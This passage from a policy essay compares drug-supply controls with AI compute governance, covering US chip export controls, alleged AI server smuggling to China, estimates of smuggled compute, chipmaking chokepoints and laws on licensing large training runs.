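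Outsiders can verify only part of this claim. Comparing import and export permits can expose a forged document or a shipment that never arrived, but it cannot show what happens after a drug reaches a licensed importer. The INCB depends on governments for that information. American misuse of prescription opioids could therefore grow without any irregularity in the international paperwork. In 2008, INCB figures showed the United States consuming more than 80 per cent of the world's oxycodone and 99 per cent of its hydrocodone. The figures showed extraordinarily high use, but they could not distinguish patients from pill-mill customers.

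The estimates can also be too low. INCB (2026) attributes some of the shortage of morphine in developing countries to national estimates that may not reflect medical need. If one government can underestimate its needs without the INCB correcting the figure, another can probably overestimate them. The INCB also names trafficking in pharmaceutical opioids as its main concern in Africa. Some of those drugs may come from illegal factories or fall outside the treaties, so the trafficking does not disprove the claim about diversion. The claim is plausible for shipments between licensed firms in different countries, but nobody has shown that it holds for the rest of the supply chain.

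### Liability and the power to refuse

Licensing made it possible to identify the companies responsible and punish some of them. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and were fined $634 million. Cities and other communities later filed thousands of lawsuits against drug companies. By February 2026, a public archive of opioid litigation material held more than 6.6 million documents, including internal emails and sales reports of the kind that illegal laboratories rarely leave.

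However, most of these penalties came after the harm. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reported that many companies defended themselves by saying they had produced no more than the DEA allowed. Legal supply fell when the agency finally became stricter. Opioid prescriptions declined by more than 36 per cent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). But heroin and illicit fentanyl were widely available by then.

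The closed system failed because the DEA kept approving more production and rarely stopped the registered firms and doctors who supplied the excess. To prevent that, a regulator has to examine its records in time to act, distinguish legitimate demand from excess, and refuse licensed businesses even when they can afford to fight in court. A regulator that licensed AI developers would have to do the same.

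## AI chips: export licences and smuggling to China

American export controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of precursor control for AI. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, and smugglers have built a large trade in sending them without one. However, the controls aim to limit one rival state's access to compute, whereas a training ban would apply to everyone. American companies and buyers in many other countries can still buy as many chips as they can afford, so any legal sale abroad could supply a smuggler.

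China also does not help enforce the controls. The United States prosecutes the exporters, but selling the same chips inside China is legal. In the fentanyl trade the roles are reversed, since the importing country wants the shipments stopped and the exporting country is reluctant to act. A ban that both governments supported would be easier to enforce than the chip controls.

### The rules since 2022

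Before 2022 the United States mainly restricted chipmaking machines and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, describes the later controls in *Diversion and resale* (2026). In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control all chips with certain technical characteristics, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the department required a licence for those too.

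The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports. Washington now considers sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This case-by-case review excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

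The licence rule covers re-exports as well as direct exports, so a company in Malaysia that forwards a restricted server to China also needs American permission. Conspiring to break the rule is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### From an American factory to a Chinese buyer

The most detailed public case involves servers made by Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name Supermicro, which is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it.

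The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged smuggling route. Brokers found customers in China. Liaw and Chang then told executives at a South-East Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

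Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, soon after the United States restricted the H20.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Auditors who visited a warehouse in August 2025 allegedly found non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

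The holds resembled the suspicious-order checks in the opioid trade and had a similar weakness. Liaw, one of the people allegedly removing the holds, was also in charge of business development and therefore responsible for winning sales.

A court has confirmed only part of this account. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). His plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or establish how many servers reached China. Chang remains a fugitive.

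On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Sam Shao, a Chinese executive who is also a fugitive, to the case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China. Supermicro had put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If that is true, the hold changed the name and country on the order but did not stop the customer from trying to buy. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that his company had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting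 its chips.

### Estimating the whole trade

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. It measured compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

The first method is to count chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of that compute. Very little of the total has been established in court. The plea agreement in another case, Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s.

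Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers had arrived. The evidence on Megaspeed was that it had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's data centres, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had gone to China.

The researchers then added an estimate of undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 per cent of diverted compute had been detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60. This rate is higher than they would assume for drug smuggling, because finding a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. An investigator who catches a company that has been diverting servers for a year can trace its past purchases, whereas a customs officer who seizes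 a parcel of heroin may learn nothing about earlier ones. The researchers therefore drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

That comparison suits large schemes run through registered companies better than it suits a trader with a few dozen chips. The estimated total also depends heavily on the detection rate chosen. If the known cases put 150,000 H100-equivalents in China, the total would be under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, but 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

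Epoch AI's second method starts with the resale market inside China, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It allowed for larger vendors during the H20 ban of 2025, when, according to the *Financial Times*, more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in about three months. It then added chips that buyers had arranged to import themselves, assuming that vendors and brokers handled about 82 per cent of the trade.

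The diversion method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China, and the resale method gave about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging the two methods produced a narrower interval than either method's own. The narrower interval would be fully justified only if the methods' errors were independent, but both rely on press investigations and share some cases.

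The December indictment also complicates the total in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and Supermicro as separate cases because Megaspeed seemed to buy from other suppliers. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers, Epoch AI may have counted them twice. But servers that other companies ordered on Megaspeed's behalf might not be in Megaspeed's import records, and those would raise the total.

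### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

The best-known earlier estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three sets of figures into H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

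| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are fairly close, but this is only weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same CNAS work. They differ mostly because Epoch AI assumed that a larger share of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

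Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because exporters in Malaysia have a reason to hide restricted servers from customs, while importers in China risk much less by declaring them.

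At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if many of the servers contained older chips. That is compatible with Epoch AI's total, since Malaysia is only one route. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. The two countries may classify the same goods differently, and Malaysia may not count goods in transit through its ports as exports.

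On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. CNAS had estimated that they made up only 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent.

None of these shares measures leakage, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. They would probably have bought far more than smugglers delivered, so leakage could be low even though smuggled chips make up a large share of what China has.

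### What smugglers earn and what enforcement costs

According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. The margin varies widely. One trader's chips cost about $180 million and sold for $230 million, while another's cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million.

These mark-ups are small by the standards of the drug trade. Before the 2001 shortage, heroin sold in New South Wales for about five times its Hong Kong price. A low premium suggests that smugglers faced little risk or that many of them were competing. In December 2024, CNAS found signs of competition in 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

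Even a modest premium on an order this large is worth a lot of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had made about $140 million. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, was spending about $55 million a year on all export enforcement, including the rules on trade with Russia. That budget had fallen in real terms while the bureau's duties grew. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

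The bureau also lacks records of where chips go after their first sale, a problem that more money alone would not solve. CNAS proposed that companies notify the bureau whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. Drug agencies already receive similar reports, including export notices for precursors and sales reports for opioids. The opioid crisis showed that such records achieve little unless officials read them in time.

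### Transit countries and rented computers

In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officers have since made at least two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose title gives the value in Singapore dollars. In October they seized another 30.

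Both shipments were bound for other Asian destinations. But *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that officials did not identify the buyer, the chip manufacturer or the destination in the October case, so it is not certain that those servers were going to China. The October seizure was worth less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the trade data.

Malaysia is now working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, which is having some effect on legal businesses. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If Malaysia becomes too risky, smugglers may move elsewhere. The alleged Japanese order shows how easily that could happen, since a new route may need only another company willing to buy the chips in its own name.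 No figures yet show whether the trade as a whole has shifted.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. American rules generally allow this if the customer is not under sanctions and does not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. Epoch AI left rented compute out of its smuggling estimates, so they understate China's total access to advanced chips.

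Renting chips abroad defeats much of the purpose of the export controls, but it would be less of a problem for a training ban. American inspectors cannot reach chips smuggled into China, but a cooperative government in a country such as Malaysia could find the owner of rented chips there and order it to cut off a customer. The owner would need to know who the customer was, which is why some proposals include identity checks.

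### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification would make it harder to move a chip unnoticed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers could narrow the area further. GPS would be less useful, because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

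A fast reply can show that a chip is near its declared location, but a slow one does not show that it is in China, because the network may be congested. Regulators would also have to decide what to do about a chip that stops replying, which could be in China, broken or switched off. CNAS suggested requiring owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips were outside China.

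Location verification would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme much harder to hide, because a replica server that can satisfy an auditor checking boxes and serial numbers cannot send the reply that only the real chip can produce. But it does not prevent remote rental, since a chip in Malaysia passes the test even if its user is in Beijing.

The cost looks small, and a test on H100s has already worked. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is a tiny fraction of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone.

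In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

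Nvidia's concern about trust is harder to dismiss, because foreign customers may suspect that a chip able to report its location has other hidden functions. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. Location reporting does not require a remote off switch or access to customers' data, but wary buyers may not believe this. If enough buyers switched to Huawei, the United States would lose sales and some of the control those sales give it. In 2025 Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and supply, which limited that risk.

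Nvidia has since moved towards tracking, announcing in late 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### The bills in Congress

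The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signal-based verification or periodic inspections.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the inspection option because the bill does not require visits to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged Supermicro replicas support the point. If owners have time to prepare, inspectors may find only what the owners have arranged. If the Commerce Department chose the easiest option, it could comply with the law and still be deceived in the same way.

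Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. A third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips.

Congressional leaders agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December 2026, his first signal of support for the bills. The measures were not yet law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging colleagues to pass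 them. Nvidia helped to defeat a similar measure in 2025, so the leaders' agreement does not guarantee passage.

### Whether China is still short of compute

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. That would imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's total, including the smuggled chips. The smuggled compute roughly equalled the holdings of one American company, xAI. Chinese buyers were also willing to pay a premium, which they would not have done if they could get equally good chips at home. By 2025, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips.

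The opposing case is that the grey market has grown faster than enforcement. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled in a year. Some Chinese start-ups and resellers said restricted chips were easy to get, and in September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Prosecutors have broken up some large operations since then, which may have reduced the flow, but the chips that had already arrived can still train models.

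Export controls have probably kept China's total compute well below what its companies would otherwise have bought, but buyers with enough money and the right contacts have still obtained advanced chips. That result is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on unlicensed training, where a single illegal run could matter. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, they would be equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, nearly three times as many as a developer would need to reach the EU's training threshold in a month.

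Methaqualone became scarce in the United States after foreign governments closed the factories and Congress ended legal sales. Chip factories, by contrast, still supply a huge legal market, and export controls are meant to keep one group of customers from getting the chips after they leave the factory. The controls can work only if sellers and governments track chips after the first sale and refuse suspicious orders even when the profits are large. So far, American enforcement has come too late to prevent the largest known diversions.

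## Chipmaking machines and memory: control at the factory

Only a few companies make the AI chips that smugglers buy. The United States and its allies restrict what several of them may sell to China, and some of these restrictions have held better than those on finished chips.

### From lithography to packaging

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it to make chips. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, print smaller features by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can print even smaller features by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but this is slower and costs more. ASML also has an estimated 98.7 per cent of the immersion market, according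 to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

The next stage is fabrication, in which a factory turns wafers into processors. TSMC in Taiwan does this for Nvidia. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly relies on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, which has to use DUV machines. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's.

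An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging company then joins the processor and the memory in a single unit. Packaging is a poor chokepoint because Chinese firms have decades of experience in it, and Epoch AI found that American export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding chips in layers, an advanced form of packaging.

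### Why a lithography machine is hard to smuggle

An EUV machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. That is too heavy to move in unmarked boxes, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did with servers. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China.

There are also very few machines to watch. ASML (2026) reports selling 153 new lithography machines of all types in the first half of the year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. A regulator could keep a file on every lithography machine and visit each one, which would be impossible for chips.

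A stolen machine would also be hard to run without its maker. Servicing and upgrading installed machines made up 29 per cent of ASML's sales in the same six months. This dependence on the maker gives governments some control after delivery. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills before Congress, would ban both the sale and servicing of immersion machines for five Chinese companies, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Chinese factories are preparing for such a ban by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

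Parts and knowledge are easier to move than whole machines. Huawei has tried to recruit ASML engineers since at least 2020, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, and ASML's confidentiality clauses are hard to enforce in China.

### What China bought before the rules tightened

The restrictions on DUV machines, which now make all of China's advanced chips, are much looser than those on EUV machines. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's machine sales that year. Its share fell to 33 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026. Tighter rules may explain part of the decline, but Chinese companies had also bought heavily in advance. In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was already predicting a significant fall in sales to China after two very strong years,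 according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025).

Chinese companies also bought memory in advance. They accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last few months of 2024, and the United States announced controls on it that December. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent of the stacks went to Huawei. Making chips uses up memory, as making a drug uses up its precursor, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

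American and Taiwanese rules restrict TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. Huawei got around these rules in 2024 by obtaining roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Investigators who took apart Huawei's processors found that they matched the ones TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules.

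The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), The Decoder reported. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. TSMC's near-monopoly did not keep the dies from Huawei because TSMC was mistaken about who its customer was.

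### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia makes more chips, and they are much more powerful. Huawei's output has the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

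Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026.

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

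On these figures, a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign HBM, and half use none. The smuggling estimates are speculative, as Epoch AI says, because they come from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping own-brand HBM from a source it did not name.

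Other evidence points to a severe shortage. The 910C had sold out in China by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). In September the price of the 950DT passed 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM, and that smugglers were bringing it in through Hong Kong using decoy processors.

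The export controls are one cause, and a worldwide shortage of memory is another. Even Nvidia is planning to put less memory in a future chip. But Nvidia can buy from all three leading suppliers, while Huawei has to rely on smugglers and on Chinese companies that are still learning to make HBM.

Fabrication is less of a constraint than it was. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027, more than enough for Huawei's needs. But other Chinese designers want the same wafers and memory. Cambricon, for example, set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

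### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machines still need testing and contain important parts from Japan. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier prototype by one of the teams involved to a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

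EUV is much further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, some working under false names. They copied parts of ASML's design and used components from its older machines. The prototype can generate EUV light but had not made a chip as of the latest reports. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's commercial machines need about 600. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source that it says contains 90 per cent Chinese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

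Huawei also hopes to manage without EUV by stacking layers of processor circuits. This would be displacement to another method, as when methamphetamine producers found a recipe that needed no ephedrine. Huawei already uses the technique in part of a phone chip, where it reports fitting 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. Large AI chips are harder to stack because a bigger piece of silicon, or die, is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work, only 12 per cent of the largest AI dies would. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but fewer than 2 per cent of the AI stacks, even if the bonding never failed. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030.

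### Whether denial pays for its own replacement

One objection to these controls is that they fund China's own suppliers. If Chinese companies cannot rely on foreign suppliers, they have to buy from domestic ones, which can then use the money to improve their products.

China's figures since 2022 fit this argument. The share of equipment that Chinese chip factories buy from domestic suppliers rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in three years, according to China's semiconductor industry association. Naura, a large toolmaker, took in more than four times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020. The government is directing a $47.5 billion investment fund towards lithography and chip-design software. The controls have also sent customers to Huawei. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from about 90 per cent before the controls to 50 per cent by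 May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in having the controls lifted.

China decided to replace foreign hardware well before 2022. Its 2017 plan for AI listed hardware as a weakness, and large state investments followed. Huawei released its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2019. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025, so China had probably begun catching up before the 2022 controls. Beijing also requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new factory capacity from Chinese suppliers. That rule would raise the domestic share even if every foreign tool were freely available.

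Nobody can tell how much China would have invested without the controls, or whether Beijing would have imposed the same purchasing rule. American restrictions on Huawei began before 2022, so a before-and-after comparison has no clear starting date. The controls probably made Chinese factories more willing to accept inferior domestic tools, but nobody knows by how much.

Denying China foreign equipment seems to encourage replacement mainly where local engineers are already close to a working product. Chinese suppliers have only 18 per cent of the domestic market in lithography, mostly in less advanced machines, but more than 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, two other steps in making a chip. EUV lithography is not among China's successes even though foreign suppliers have never sold it there, so denial alone does not seem enough to produce a substitute. In March 2026 several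 leaders of the Chinese chip industry called its toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak", although they were also arguing for more state support.

### How long the controls may last

Beijing wants its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Asia Times. Langdao Silex promises a commercial light source in three to five years. Specialists interviewed by Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suggested that the announcements were partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

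François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, thinks China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML needed another 15 years to bring EUV into commercial use, but Chinese engineers know that the method works and have ASML's machines to copy. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has dismissed the competitive threat from Chinese lithography companies, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), but he would be expected to tell investors that whether or not it was true. The early 2030s seem the earliest plausible date for useful production, since the machine needs more than a working light source and has to run reliably for thousands of wafers.

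The memory shortage will probably ease sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow over the same period, so with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

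Even so, Huawei's output is already large enough to matter for a training ban. The 240,000 chips that Huawei may make with Chinese HBM in 2026 are equivalent on paper to about 120,000 H100s, twelve times the number a developer would need to reach the EU's training threshold in a month. Training on them is still difficult. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish. But another Chinese company, iFlytek, had reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024.

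Controlling foreign factories can therefore keep China well behind the largest American developers until about 2030, and perhaps for several years longer, but it can no longer keep Chinese developers below the EU threshold. A training ban at that level would require Beijing to supervise its own chip factories, which are still few enough for it to do so.

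## Licensing large training runs

A training licence would limit what developers do with the AI chips they have, including those they bought legally, whereas chip controls limit how many they can obtain. Current laws mostly require disclosure rather than a licence, and most American licensing proposals would apply when a company releases a model, after training is over.

A drug manufacturer needs DEA registration and a quota before it makes a batch. Licensing only the release of AI models would be like letting anyone manufacture fentanyl but requiring permission to sell it. The weights would exist before the developer needed a license, so the developer could use the model internally and a thief could copy it.

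### Laws that require disclosure

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and does not have to wait for an answer before training. The Commission can later restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, but it has no power over the training run.

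California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in applying its law will affect AI policy elsewhere.

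Neither state fully exempts companies with low revenue, but a federal draft of June 2026 would have. The draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded start-up with no product could therefore have trained a very large model without any duties under the draft.

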